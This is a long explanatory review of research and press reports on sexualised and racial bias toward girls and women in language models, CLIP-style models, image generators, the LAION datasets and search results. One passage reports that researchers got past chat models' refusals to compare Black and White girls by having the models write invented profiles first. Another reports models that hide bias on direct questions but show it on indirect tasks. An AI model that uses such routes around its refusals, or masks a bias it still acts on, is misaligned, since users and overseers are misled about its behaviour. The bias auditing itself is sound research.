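Six of the seven models rated Black girls higher than White girls. GPT-4o rated White girls higher, which Castleman and Korolova suggest may be a sign of overcorrection in its safety training. GPT-3.5 did not rate Latina girls above White girls in their results, although they write that every model did.

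All seven models also rated Black girls higher on three flattering traits included as a check, "sweet", "kind" and "gentle". The average gap between Black and White girls was 0.43 points for these traits and 0.62 for the others. Much of the apparent bias could therefore be a general tendency to rate Black girls higher on any trait.

The check is imperfect because the scale stops at 5. On the flattering traits, Llama-3.1-70B rated Black girls 5.00 and White girls 4.44, so it could not have widened that gap by rating Black girls higher. The adultification traits left more room for a difference, and the gap there reached 1.71.

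The ratings reveal little about sexualised associations, because only "intimate" has much to do with sex or romance, and the averages combine it with words such as "sassy" and "defiant". A high score for "innocent" would suggest the opposite of a high score for the other words, unless the researchers reversed it.

### Adultification bias: choices between profiles

Many chat models refuse to say whether a Black or a White girl deserves the harsher punishment. Castleman and Korolova got round this by having four of the models invent profiles for two girls, whose names suggested their race, and then assign each girl one of two outcomes. There were four scenarios, with 240 prompts for each:

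- one girl committed a minor crime and the other was wrongly accused
- one gets a suspension from school and the other a detention
- one kissed her date and the other held hands
- one gets a test for sexually transmitted infections (STIs) and the other does not

The score is the share of Black-named girls who got the first outcome minus the share of White-named girls who did. If each pair contains one of each outcome, a score of 0.20 means that 60% of Black-named girls and 40% of White-named girls got the first outcome. An asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05.

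| Black compared with White | guilty | suspension | kissed | STI test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | 0.16* | 0.14* | 0.20* |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.03 | 0.09* | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.08 | 0.14* | 0.11* | −0.01 |

The paper's introduction lists presumed guilt among the biases it found, but no model showed it. The most consistent result was harsher punishment, which appeared in three of the four models. The evidence about sex is more limited. Two models more often had the Black-named girl kiss her date, and only GPT-4o more often sent her for an STI test.

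GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B gave the STI test more often to the White-named girl than to the Asian-named girl, with scores of −0.14 and −0.15, so a general prejudice against minorities would not explain the pattern. With Latina names, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 chose the Latina-named girl for the test slightly more often, by about 0.1.

Names can suggest social class as well as race, so the scores may combine the effects of both. The models also generated the profiles on which they based their decisions. In one published example, Llama-3.1-70B wrote profiles in which Latasha was a year older than Erin and had been in a fight that damaged property, while Erin had only talked back to teachers. Suspending Latasha is a reasonable decision given those profiles, so if the example is typical, the bias enters when the model writes them.

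### Adultification bias: images

The other half of the study covers four image generators: Meta's, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Playground v2.5 and FLUX.1-dev. Each prompt asked for a Black or White girl in a dress, aged 10, 14 or 18, and included one of three adjectives about attractiveness. The researchers generated 360 pictures per model. For each picture, six people estimated the girl's age and rated how revealing her clothes were on a scale of 1 to 5.

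This table shows how many years older the annotators judged the Black girls to be than the White girls, with the same meaning for the asterisks:

| age in the prompt | Meta | Stable Diffusion | Playground | FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | −1.2* | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| 14 | 1.2* | −0.5 | 0.8 | −2.7 |
| 18 | 2.2* | 2.5* | 3.5* | −0.5 |

The clearest age gaps concern 18-year-olds, who are adults. For clothing, Playground had a significant gap at every age, with ratings 0.5 to 0.8 points higher for Black girls. Meta's gap was 0.2 to 0.3 points and significant only for the youngest age. Stable Diffusion and FLUX had no significant gap in clothing, but at 14 and 18 their pictures got higher (less modest) ratings overall than those of the other two models.

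Castleman and Korolova acknowledge that annotators may have adultification bias themselves. That probably doesn't fully explain the results, because biased annotators should have judged Black girls older in FLUX's pictures too, and they didn't. A bigger limitation is that all the prompts drew attention to the girl's attractiveness, so the results don't show what a neutral request would produce.

Meta's generator also refused some requests. It seemed to refuse less often when the girl was Black than when she was White or Asian, but with as few as 15 attempts per prompt, the differences were not statistically significant.

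### Story writing by newer models

Tests from 2025 and 2026 have often used children's stories, which are longer than sentence completions and closer to what people ask for. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models for bedtime stories, using matched prompts for a daughter or a son. They also varied the country and the narrator, and analysed 62,873 stories. Stories for sons placed more emphasis on agency (qualities such as initiative and independence) and less on communion (warmth and care for others) than stories for daughters.

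*Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) analyzed about 150,000 children's stories written by five models from OpenAI and DeepSeek. The prompts contained stereotypical character traits, and the researchers examined which genders the models gave the characters. Larger models followed the stereotypes known from psychology more closely than smaller ones.

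Gender stereotypes persist in recent models, but neither study was designed to measure sexual content. A request for a bedtime story also contains many clues to an innocent meaning. According to the earlier argument about short prompts, this makes it among the least likely places for a sexualised association with "girl" to appear, so clean stories would be weak evidence that the association has gone.

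*Neutrality Bites* (2026), a study of AI-written animal stories, cites earlier work by Lucy and Bamman in which GPT-3 described female characters mainly by their looks and associated male characters with power. It also cites Gillespie's finding that later models from Microsoft and OpenAI often avoided giving an ambiguous character a gender. Gillespie thought the companies had almost certainly intervened deliberately to produce this result.

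### Removed or only suppressed?

If developers have trained models to avoid visible bias, the underlying association could still affect less obvious tasks. GPT-4o's results fit this explanation well. When asked directly, it rated Black girls lower than White girls on the adultification traits, but it had the highest scores of the four models on choices about suspensions, kisses and STI tests.

The other models don't follow the same pattern. GPT-3.5 gave Black girls higher ratings but showed no significant bias against them in its choices, the opposite of what suppression would produce. Llama-3.1-70B was biased in both tests. Besides differing in subtlety, the tests involve different tasks. One requires a generalisation about a named race and the other requires fiction about two individuals, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other without suppressing any bias.

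Within each family, the larger model showed more bias in its choices. Earlier work by Bai and colleagues, which Castleman and Korolova cite, found the same trend on other tasks. Castleman and Korolova's own evidence for the trend comes from only two pairs of models, and GPT-4o differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than size.

The obvious experiment is to run both tests on the same model before and after its safety training. Researchers could do this without a company's help, because Meta publishes many of its Llama models in both versions. If the training improved the direct ratings but left the profile choices unchanged, that would be good evidence of suppression.

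### Training text and the word "girl"

A biased completion doesn't reveal which text taught it to the model. "Prostitute" after "The woman worked as" could come from pornography, but also from crime reports or novels. The HONEST results allow a partial check, because some of the French and Italian models learned from Wikipedia alone and others from Common Crawl. These are their scores for all kinds of hurtful words:

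| | likeliest completion only | 20 likeliest |
|---|---|---|
| French, Common Crawl (four models) | 13.3–18.6% | 5.4–7.1% |
| French, Wikipedia | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| Italian, Common Crawl (UmBERTo) | 5.2% | 7.1% |
| Italian, Wikipedia (UmBERTo) | 5.5% | 5.1% |

The French scores suggest that web text makes models more offensive, but the Italian scores are mixed. Nozza and colleagues found no systematic effect of training data across all their models. The scores combine sexual insults with every other kind, and results for men with results for women, so they cannot show where the sexual completions come from.

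These studies also provide little evidence about "girl" as distinct from "woman". Sheng and colleagues used "woman", OpenAI used "she", and UNESCO's tests used names. Castleman and Korolova did ask about girls, but compared them only with other girls, so their study cannot show whether models sexualise girls more than boys or women. *FairBelief* comes closest to testing the distinction. It split the HONEST terms by age and found slightly more hurtful completions for older people than for younger ones. This does not support the idea that "girl" attracts the most hurtful completions, but the comparison combines "girl" with "boy".

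Publishing HONEST's results for the sexual categories separately for "girl", "boy" and "woman" would give a better answer and take little extra work. Each of its 28 terms appears in 15 prompts with 20 completions per prompt, so there are already 300 completions per term from every model. "Teen" and "webcam" would need new prompts, including some of only one or two words.

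## Experiments on image-text models and image generators

An image generator can work from a prompt of three or four words. By the earlier argument about short prompts, sexualised associations should therefore be easier to find in image generators than in bedtime stories. Researchers have looked for these associations in the generators' training captions and in the images they produce.

### From web captions to generated images

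Image-text models such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learn to match pictures with their captions. The largest public training sets take those captions from alt text, a description that a web page's author can attach to a picture so that software can read it aloud to blind people. This text is often poor, as *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) describes. Many page authors leave it out, fill it with file names or write it to climb the search rankings. On a pornographic site, alt text probably repeats a video's title or tags.

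OpenAI has not published the 400 million pairs of pictures and captions used to train CLIP. The non-profit organisation LAION released a public substitute, *LAION-400M*, in 2021. It collected pictures and their alt text from Common Crawl, used CLIP to compute the cosine similarity between each picture and its text, and dropped every pair that scored below 0.3, which left about 414 million pairs. CLIP's associations therefore helped determine which data later models were trained on.

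Many image generators use CLIP to interpret the prompt. In VQGAN-CLIP, an early open-source system, one network draws a picture, CLIP computes how closely it matches the prompt, and the program keeps adjusting the picture to improve the match. Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in 2022, uses only CLIP's text network, which turns the prompt into vectors. These vectors guide a second network as it gradually turns random noise into an image.

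Sexualised associations can enter Stable Diffusion through either its text network or its image network. The text network learned from OpenAI's captions, and the image network from part of LAION-5B, a later collection of 5.85 billion image-caption pairs. According to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), the earliest versions learned from LAION-Aesthetics, a subset that a program had selected for picture quality. In VQGAN-CLIP, the image network learned from ImageNet, which sorts photographs into dictionary categories, so almost all of the system's information about captions comes from CLIP.

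### Searching LAION-400M

LAION put a search page online with the dataset. In September 2021, Birhane and colleagues searched it for non-sexual words and got pictures from pornographic websites. The words included "big", "small", "Asian", "Indian", "Nigerian", "Latina", "aunty", "mummy" and "abuela" (Spanish for "grandmother").

Such a search proves that the pictures are in the dataset, but it shows little about how many there are. LAION had estimated the sexual share at under 1%, but even 1% of 414 million is about 4 million pictures, enough to fill a page of results for almost any word. The search page turned the query into a CLIP vector and displayed the pictures with the nearest vectors, so a picture could come up for "aunty" even if its caption never used the word.

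The search tool itself might have caused these results, so Birhane and colleagues also searched the captions directly for three words. They then counted the matching pairs with any of seven terms, such as "porn", "sex", "adult" and "hot", in the caption or web address. The last column shows how many of those pairs LAION's own software had marked as NSFW ("not safe for work", the usual label for sexual or otherwise unsuitable content).

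| word in the caption | pairs | with one of the seven terms | of these, marked NSFW by LAION |
|---|---|---|---|
| desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 34% | 1.4% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28% | 8.6% |
| nun | 16,766 | 16% | 9.9% |

If 28% of the pictures captioned "Latina" were sexual, against 1% of all pictures, the PMI would be 4.8. A single word can therefore have a very strong sexual association even though only a small share of LAION's pictures are sexual.

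The percentages are uncertain, though. The count for "desi" is too low to include captions with "design", so Birhane and colleagues evidently matched whole words for that term. They don't say whether they did the same for the seven terms. If they didn't, their filter would have caught every web address containing "photo", because "photo" contains "hot". They also give no figure for a comparison word such as "man".

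Birhane and colleagues take the last column as a sign that LAION's NSFW label is unreliable. It could equally mean that their own filter produced many false positives, and most likely both are partly true. For "Latina", a 2022 Bloomberg investigation provides some outside support. It found explicit terms in 20% of the captions containing that word in Stable Diffusion's training data.

Birhane and colleagues found a category of harmless pictures whose alt text combined an accurate description with explicit tags. A filter that checks only the pictures would keep these pairs, and a model trained on them would still associate the everyday words with the explicit ones.

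### LAION since the audit

LAION later released LAION-5B, which is fourteen times as large. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), which found 1,008 live links in LAION-5B to known or likely child sexual abuse material (CSAM). LAION announced the same day that it was taking its datasets down (LAION, 2023).

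LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) removed 2,236 links after comparing the dataset with lists from child-protection organisations, and regards this as an upper limit because many of the links were probably dead. One of the two published versions omits about 65 million pairs, or 1.1% of the original. The other omits 176 million, or 3%, which LAION believes covers most of the sexual material. LAION-400M is also available again, as "relaion400m", to users who agree to share their contact details.

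The new versions of LAION-5B do not change models already trained on the old ones. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) notes that companies used LAION-5B to train commercial models, although its makers had advised against using it in products without careful checks. Fortune (2023) reported that Thiel also wanted download sites to withdraw an older version of Stable Diffusion, especially where people often used it to make abusive images and it had no safeguards.

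### Emotion, clothing and captions

Pornographic pictures in a dataset don't prove that a model has learned sexualised associations from them. In *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022) looked for such associations in the models themselves. (The team included Caliskan, who led the GloVe study.) They studied sexual objectification, which means treating a person as a body or a set of body parts rather than as someone with thoughts and feelings.

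They tested nine image-text models, eight from OpenAI and one, OpenCLIP, trained on LAION-400M. Their first experiment used a psychology database of photographs of ten white women, fully or partly clothed, who display anger, sadness, happiness or no emotion. They applied the WEAT formula to pictures and phrases together. For anger, they took 20 photographs of fully clothed women and 20 of partly clothed women, all displaying anger, and measured how much more strongly the models associated each set with phrases such as "angry person" and "angry woman" than with the same phrases without "angry".

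A positive score means that the model links the emotion more with the clothed women. The table shows scores for photographs of strong emotion, with an asterisk for p-values below 0.05:

| | OpenCLIP | OpenAI ViT-B/32 | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | models with a significant positive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| anger | 1.37* | 1.09* | 0.26 | 7 of 9 |
| sadness | 1.61* | 0.95* | 0.33 | 5 of 9 |
| happiness | 1.26* | 0.22 | −1.08* | 2 of 9 |

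OpenCLIP has the highest score of all nine models for each emotion. ViT-B/32 has the same basic design but was trained on OpenAI's data instead of LAION-400M, which suggests that LAION-400M strengthened the effect. ViT-L/14, whose text network Stable Diffusion uses, shows no significant effect for anger or sadness and a reversed one for happiness. This doesn't rule out the effect in Stable Diffusion, because the experiment also involved CLIP's picture network, but it does show that a bias found in one CLIP model may not be present in another.

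Wolfe and colleagues also mapped which parts of a photograph most affected its match with phrases such as "a photo of an angry person". These were the face for clothed women and the face and chest for partly clothed women.

In the second experiment, the researchers tested whether the effect also appears in a product. An automatic captioner built on ViT-B/32 generated 1,000 captions for each photograph, and the researchers counted words such as "angry", "crying" and "smiling". These words occurred less than half as often in captions for the partly clothed women. Words for anger occurred less than once per 1,000 captions for photographs of partly clothed women displaying anger.

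Both results could have a more mundane explanation. Captions tend to mention what is unusual in a photograph, and missing clothes are the most unusual thing in these, which leaves less room for facial expressions. If so, the same would happen with photographs of shirtless men. Wolfe and colleagues couldn't check this because no matching database of men existed. The experiments show that clothing affects how well these models register a woman's emotions, but they don't show that women fare worse than men.

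### Female professionals

The third experiment does include men. Wolfe and colleagues collected 20 pictures each of female and male scientists, doctors and chief executives from Google Images, leaving out anything sexually suggestive. They tested whether the women's pictures lie closer to phrases such as "person to kiss" and "person to have sex with", and the men's closer to names of the profession:

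| | OpenCLIP | OpenAI ViT-B/32 | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | models with a significant positive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| science | 0.62* | 0.60* | −0.07 | 3 of 9 |
| medicine | 0.86* | 0.37 | 1.11* | 7 of 9 |
| business | 0.89* | 1.03* | 0.68* | 8 of 9 |

The results for medicine and business are consistent across most of the models. They are good evidence of gender bias but, without a further control, only weak evidence of sexualisation. The score is the difference between two associations, so it rises as much when women's pictures are further from "chief executive officer" as when they are closer to the sexual phrases. A model that associates executives with men would get a high score even if it had no sexual associations with women. Replacing the sexual phrases with neutral ones such as "person to talk to" would show how much of the score is ordinary job stereotyping.

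### Prompts that name an age

In the fourth and best-known experiment, Wolfe and colleagues gave VQGAN-CLIP and Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompts containing only an age from 12 to 18 and the word "girl" or "boy". They generated 100 images per prompt and ran them through an NSFW classifier, which labels images as sexual or not. For ethical reasons, nobody looked at the images for ages below 18.

| share flagged as sexual | VQGAN-CLIP | Stable Diffusion |
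|---|---|---|
| girls, highest rate | 73% (age 17) | 42% (ages 14 and 18) |
| girls, age 18 | 47% | 42% |
| boys, highest rate | 9% or less | 9% or less |

In VQGAN-CLIP, the rate for girls rose during the teenage years until 17, but Stable Diffusion showed no such trend. The figures of 73% and 42% are the highest of seven ages, so they overstate the typical rate somewhat. Still, chance does not plausibly explain the gap between girls and boys, because with 100 images the 95% interval for 42% runs from about 33% to 52%.

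The classifier could be a problem. If it flags innocent pictures of girls more readily than innocent pictures of boys, it will report a gap that isn't there. To check, two of the researchers independently labelled the 200 images that VQGAN-CLIP had made for age 18:

| VQGAN-CLIP, age 18 | girls | boys | ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| classifier | 47% | 3% | 16 |
| first researcher | 75% | 9% | 8 |
| second researcher | 88% | 12% | 7 |

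The classifier labeled fewer images sexual than either person did, so for this generator and age it did not inflate the rate for girls. Of the images that people considered sexual, it missed a larger share for boys than for girls, which exaggerated the ratio between them. By the researchers' own labels, images of girls were sexual seven or eight times as often as images of boys, compared with sixteen times by the classifier's.

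This check could be biased, because the two researchers knew what the study was about and could hardly have missed which images were meant to be of girls. "Sexually suggestive" is also a matter of judgement, and their results differed by 13 points. But the bias would have to be very large to explain the difference between 9% and 75%.

Nobody did the same for Stable Diffusion, whose more realistic images might lead the classifier to make different mistakes. Stable Diffusion also has its own filter, which replaces suspect images with a black one, and the published rates appear to include these. If only 9% of its images of girls were really sexual, the same as the highest rate for boys, the software would have had to wrongly flag more than a third of the rest to reach 42%. Such classifiers have a record of flagging women more than men, so the rate for girls is probably somewhat inflated, but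 an error large enough to account for the whole gap is much less likely.

The rates for ages 12 to 17 come from software and haven't been verified. The human labels at age 18 make a large gap at those younger ages believable, particularly for VQGAN-CLIP, but they don't confirm any specific rate.

Because no prompt used "woman", the experiment also can't distinguish a generator that reacts to the word "girl" from one that sexualises all young women. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that the ages 16 and 17 may themselves have sexual connotations in CLIP, which would fit the jump in VQGAN-CLIP's rates. The captions CLIP learned from are the most likely source of the jump, since VQGAN-CLIP's drawing network learned from ImageNet.

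### How much of a model's bias comes from its captions

Researchers have measured the link between captions and models, at least for gender. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to find the people in the dataset's pictures and label about 200 million of them by apparent gender. For each of more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "client", they then calculated what share of the pictures with that word in the caption were of women, leaving out pictures of mixed groups.

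These shares predicted the models' behaviour well. In a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, a straight-line fit accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation in how strongly the model associated words with women, depending on the test pictures. For two early versions of Stable Diffusion, it accounted for about 64% of the variation in how often a word produced an image of a woman.

The remaining third or so could come from indirect links, such as words that share neighbours, or from the training process. Girrbach and colleagues didn't measure sexual content, and a correlation across words can't prove that changing the captions would change the model. Still, their finding shows that direct co-occurrence, the simplest explanation, accounts for most of the gender bias, and it makes it more plausible that captions pairing "Latina" with explicit terms affect what models learn.

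### Generators since 2022

No one appears to have repeated the age experiment on a generator released in 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether default images of girls have changed. The lack of replications is understandable, because a successful one would produce images that are illegal in many countries. Wolfe and colleagues withheld the code for the same reason. Castleman and Korolova's 2025 adultification study did test newer generators, but it compared girls only with other girls.

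For *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), Doh, Gulati and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2022) and 3.5 Medium (2024) to generate 26,400 images of Asian, Black and White women and men. Most prompts included a trait such as "intelligent" or "unhappy", but they generated 200 images per group without one. An NSFW classifier from the same software project that Wolfe and colleagues used flagged images of women more often than images of men for both versions. The researchers also noticed more exposed skin in the images of women, whatever the trait.

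Stability AI made substantial changes between the two versions. It hasn't disclosed the training data for 3.5, but its documentation describes NSFW filtering and captions written by another AI model. Such captions should weaken the connection between everyday words and pornographic titles, since the model describes the picture instead of copying a video's tags, but the gap persisted. Doh and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may be biased against women, and they didn't have people check its labels.

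They also compared faces from prompts that named no trait with faces from prompts for "attractive" and "unattractive" people. In the older version, most groups of faces leaned slightly towards "unattractive" or showed no clear lean. In the newer one, the faces of women of all three races leaned towards "attractive". Men's faces did not lean that way when compared using CLIP, and did so only slightly or not at all when compared using a face-recognition model. The default woman seems to have become more beautiful, which isn't the same as more sexual, but it does mean that the newer version treats women and men less alike.

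People's ratings give a more favourable picture than the classifier's. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), participants gave significantly lower NSFW ratings to images of women from neutral prompts than to images of women from negative prompts or images of men from positive or negative prompts. The study doesn't list a significant difference between women and men in neutral prompts, so it doesn't show that default images of women are less sexual than those of men. But the ratings are hard to reconcile with the idea that generators now sexualise women whenever the prompt allows it.

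The problem may come from reward models as well as captions. Reward models are programs that score images for quality, usually after learning from people's choices between pairs of images, and developers often use them to improve generators. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) used three fast generators and repeatedly adjusted each image's random starting noise to raise the image's score. The prompts described people in everyday situations, such as holding a phone.

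When Abdel Magid and colleagues optimised images to score higher on one reward model, PickScore, the share that a classifier flagged as NSFW rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. PickScore learned from the choices of anonymous users of a public website, who may have preferred more revealing pictures of women. These images are not default outputs, and the researchers optimised them more strongly than an ordinary user would. The result still suggests that even if a developer cleaned every caption, training the generator to match people's preferences could bring sexualised images back.

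Work on job stereotypes doesn't show steady improvement either. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared 8,000 images of people at work from four generations of Stable Diffusion and found that SDXL, a later version, was more skewed towards men than version 1.5. In a small preliminary test, OpenAI's GPT-image-1 was less biased on four of five occupations. Few comparisons include a recent commercial generator, and this one doesn't cover sexual content.

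Even if such a generator gave clean results, its maker might only have suppressed the association, as with chat models. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, found something similar in four models that answer questions about pictures. When shown a worker whose gender wasn't visible, most of the models avoided "he" and "she" in their descriptions. When they had to guess, all four called at least 88% of the hairdressers male, and for some occupations the models' internal vectors leaned towards women even when they answered "male".

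## Audits and reports of products in use

Journalists, researchers and ordinary users have found sexualised results in search engines, advertising tools, photo apps and the filters that social networks apply to posts. The harm to women and girls takes three forms:

- demeaning portrayal, such as a page of pornography in answer to a search for "black girls"
- worse service, such as a search for "lesbian" that turns up pornography instead of information
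- lost visibility or income, such as a filter that hides a photographer's work

None of the people affected asked for sexual content. These cases differ from deliberate "nudification", in which a user uses software to make a real person in a photo appear undressed. EU law has banned nudification since 2 December 2026.

Outsiders can usually see only a product's inputs and outputs, so none of these cases proves that word co-occurrence was the cause. Co-occurrence is often a plausible cause, along with others such as advertisers' demand and users' clicks.

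A search engine can return pornography for "girl" without having learned any sexualised association, because a page can match the search simply by containing the word. If pornographic sites use "girl" as a label on millions of pages, those pages are candidates for the results, and the search engine's ranking determines whether anyone sees them.

### Demeaning portrayal in search results

Safiya Noble, a UCLA professor who studies search engines, first googled "black girls" in 2009. In a 2018 Time extract from her book *Algorithms of Oppression*, she describes a first page full of pornography, although her query contained no sexual word. She counted the words in the text of the results, which included "teen", "hot", "big" and a misspelt "galleries" as well as explicit terms. "Teen" and "galleries" are also in GloVe's obscene group, which suggests that the search results and the word vectors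 drew on similar pages.

Noble puts much of the blame on money. In her account, users' clicks and paid advertising determine how a search engine represents women, and Google did not block explicit content from its advertising system until 2014. Noble (2013) argued in *Google search* that advertising sells social identities to the highest bidder. Pornographic sites' use of "black girls" as a label is therefore one of several possible causes of her search results. Her searches can't be used to separate these causes, since a page could rank first because it repeated the phrase, because people clicked on it, or both.

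Noble wrote about Google's results for "black girls" in a magazine in 2012, and about five months later she noticed that Google had changed them. She doesn't claim credit, and Google made no official statement. The change seems to have lasted, since in 2020 the same search led to non-profit groups such as Black Girls Code.

Searches for women of particular nationalities had not improved in the same way. *'Racy' women on Google image search* (2021), by journalists at the German broadcaster DW, analysed over 20,000 images and websites. The journalists used Google's own image-analysis software to flag "racy" pictures, a category that includes skimpy clothing and provocative poses, and checked every flagged picture by hand. The rate of racy pictures was 4% for "American women", 5% for "German women" and 41% for "Brazilian women".

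When DW searched for "mulheres brasileiras", Portuguese for "Brazilian women", the rate was only 9%. The software may well be biased against women, but that can't easily explain the gap between 41% and 9%, because both searches were for Brazilian women.

Different people use the words in each language. Brazilians writing about themselves mostly write in Portuguese, whereas English pages about "Brazilian women" include those of marriage agencies looking for foreign customers. Co-occurrence is a plausible cause here, with better evidence than in most of these cases. But English-speaking users may also click on different pictures, and DW had no data on clicks.

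The websites behind the pictures fit this explanation. Of the first 100 image results for "Ukrainian women", 61 linked to pages that DW's reporters judged to be sexist or objectifying, compared with 16 for "German women". Many of the 61 pages were run by "mail-order bride" services. Google acknowledged that its results reflected stereotypes on the web and affected women of colour in particular. It said that the way people organise and label information online influences what appears, and that it was working on "scalable solutions", which it did not fully explain.

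Urman and Makhortykh (2022), in *Foreign beauties want to meet you*, ran a larger audit of Google's text results. They combined 242 national, ethnic, regional and religious terms with seven words ("people", "women", "men", "females", "males", "girls" and "boys") to make 1,694 queries. They ran these repeatedly in July and August 2020 through servers in the United States and Ireland.

Of the queries that regularly drew adverts, 83% in the American results and 88% in the Irish ones were about women or girls. Over 90% of the adverts were for dating or mail-order bride sites. The query "Ukrainian females" drew the most adverts, about seven per search.

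Advertisers' demand is the obvious cause of these adverts. A sexualised association with the word "women" can't explain why even a search for "Ukrainian males" brought up adverts for Ukrainian women, one of which promised seven women to every man.

Urman and Makhortykh also checked whether advertisers were simply buying the most popular searches. They took the ten queries with the most adverts and ranked each against random queries that had none, in groups of five, where 1 is the most popular. The results were mixed. "Russian women" had an average rank of about 2, and "Russian females" between 3.6 and 4.9. Across all ten queries, the average was 3.4 in the United States and 3.1 in Ireland, close to the 3 expected by chance. Popularity therefore explains little either way, although Urman and Makhortykh conclude that nearly all ten were less popular than the random queries.

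The evidence about unpaid search results is weaker. Urman and Makhortykh trained word2vec vectors on the text of the results and measured whether words were more closely associated with women or men. Most words for sex, dating and appearance, including "sexy" and "gorgeous", were closer to women, but "porn" and "erotic" were closer to men. The collections were small for this method, with vocabularies of about 28,000 words. In the Irish results, "Luxembourger" ranked as the most sexualised nationality, closely followed by "Dutch" and "Scandinavian". Luxembourg has no such reputation, so some of this ranking is probably noise.

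Advertising might also influence the unpaid results. In the United States, sites that bought adverts supplied 2.9% of the unpaid links for queries with adverts and 2.3% for queries without them, a small but statistically significant difference. There was no such difference in Ireland. Urman and Makhortykh say their audit cannot identify where the sexualisation comes from.

### Demeaning portrayal in generated images

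In late 2022, Prisma Labs' photo app Lensa became very popular for its "Magic Avatars", which are stylised portraits of the user. The user uploads 10 to 20 photos of their face, and the app trains a personal version of Stable Diffusion on them (Guinness, *The good and the bad of Lensa’s AI portraits*).

*The Viral AI avatar App Lensa Undressed Me* (MIT Technology Review, 2022) describes the 100 portraits the app made of Melissa Heikkilä, a journalist of Asian heritage. Sixteen were topless, and another 14 showed her in very little clothing and sexualised poses. She wrote that her male colleagues "got to be astronauts, explorers, and inventors". Mia Mercado, a writer who is half Filipina, complained that most of her avatars showed a vaguely Asian woman with a large chest.

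These are a few journalists' experiences, with no counts for men or for women of other backgrounds. But the difference between Heikkilä's results and her colleagues' is large, and it fits what Birhane et al. found when they searched LAION-400M for "Asian".

Prisma Labs said that "occasional sexualization" affected all genders, though in different ways, and attributed it to Stable Diffusion's training data. It told Polygon that the data was unfiltered, so neither it nor Stable Diffusion's developer could have consciously introduced a bias, and that AI was "holding a mirror to our society". "Unfiltered" is an overstatement, because the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on LAION-Aesthetics, a selected subset. The claim that AI reflects society also wouldn't explain why almost a third of one journalist's portraits were topless or barely dressed.

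Co-occurrence in captions is a plausible cause, but it is hard to test with Lensa. Users upload photos of their faces and don't write prompts, so the association could come from words the app adds in a hidden prompt or from the faces themselves. Telling which would require running the same photos with different prompts.

Shane Jones, an engineering lead at Microsoft, wrote in letters to the company's board and the US Federal Trade Commission that when the prompt for Copilot Designer was just "car accident", some of the pictures included a sexually objectified woman. Copilot Designer is Microsoft's image generator, based on OpenAI's DALL-E 3. O'Brien (2024) reported on the letters in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*.

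Microsoft said it was committed to addressing employees' concerns, appreciated Jones's efforts to test its technology, and had recommended its internal reporting channels to him. Jones thought the "core issue" lay in DALL-E 3, but said that ChatGPT, which used the same model, didn't give the same harmful results because OpenAI had added different safeguards. If he is right, the products' results differed because of each company's safeguards rather than what the model had learned.

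Jones's letter doesn't give a rate, and "car accident" isn't a familiar pornographic label, so co-occurrence is only a possible explanation. The generator may instead have tended to add sexualised women to many kinds of scenes. Running the prompts "car accident", "kitchen fire" and "flooded street" a hundred times each would have been a quick check.

### Worse service for people who search

In 2019, French speakers who googled "lesbienne" got pornography. The news site Numerama and a campaign called SEO_lesbienne drew attention to the problem. According to PinkNews' *Google France changes algorithm for ‘lesbian’ search term to show less porn* (2019), searches for "gay" and "trans" returned Wikipedia pages, articles and specialist blogs. The pornographic links appeared beneath Google's Pride banner.

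The main harm was to people who needed information. Fanchon Mayaudon-Nehlig, a spokesperson for the campaign, told Dazed that she first searched for the word as a teenager questioning her orientation, and was disgusted by what she found and unprepared for it.

Pandu Nayak, Google's vice president of search quality, called the results "terrible". He said Google had developed algorithms to put a non-pornographic meaning first wherever a word reasonably had one. Metro Weekly (2019) reported that by 18 July the campaign and Numerama had noticed that "lesbienne" produced ordinary results. Danny Sullivan, Google's search spokesman, later confirmed the change, according to Search Engine Journal.

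Co-occurrence is very likely part of the explanation, since pornographic sites use "lesbienne" as a label and so match the query. But it can't be the whole explanation, because "gay" is also a pornographic label and that search worked properly. Google also fixed the first page of results just by changing how it ranked pages, and the French web can't have changed much in the few weeks between the complaint and the correction.

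Nayak compared the "lesbienne" case to Google's efforts with "girl" and "teen", and The Next Web (2019) reported him saying that "school girl" and "teen" often brought up pornography. The same year, the actress Natalie Morales searched for "Latina teen" to find pictures for a presentation and found only pornography, whereas "teen" alone gave her "all the normal teenager stuff".

Her experience resembles the earlier calculation for "webcam girl", which also combined two innocent words. A simpler explanation is that Google may already have corrected the results for "teen" but not for longer phrases.

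In March 2022, Google announced that it was using BERT, the contextual model described earlier, to judge whether a search was seeking explicit content. Dave reported in *Google cuts racy results by 30% for searches like 'Latina teenager'* that explicit results for such searches had fallen by 30% in a year. Besides "Latina teenager", the affected queries included "latina yoga instructor", "la chef lesbienne" and "college dorm room". Like "webcam", "college dorm room" is an everyday term that evidently appears in pornographic titles.

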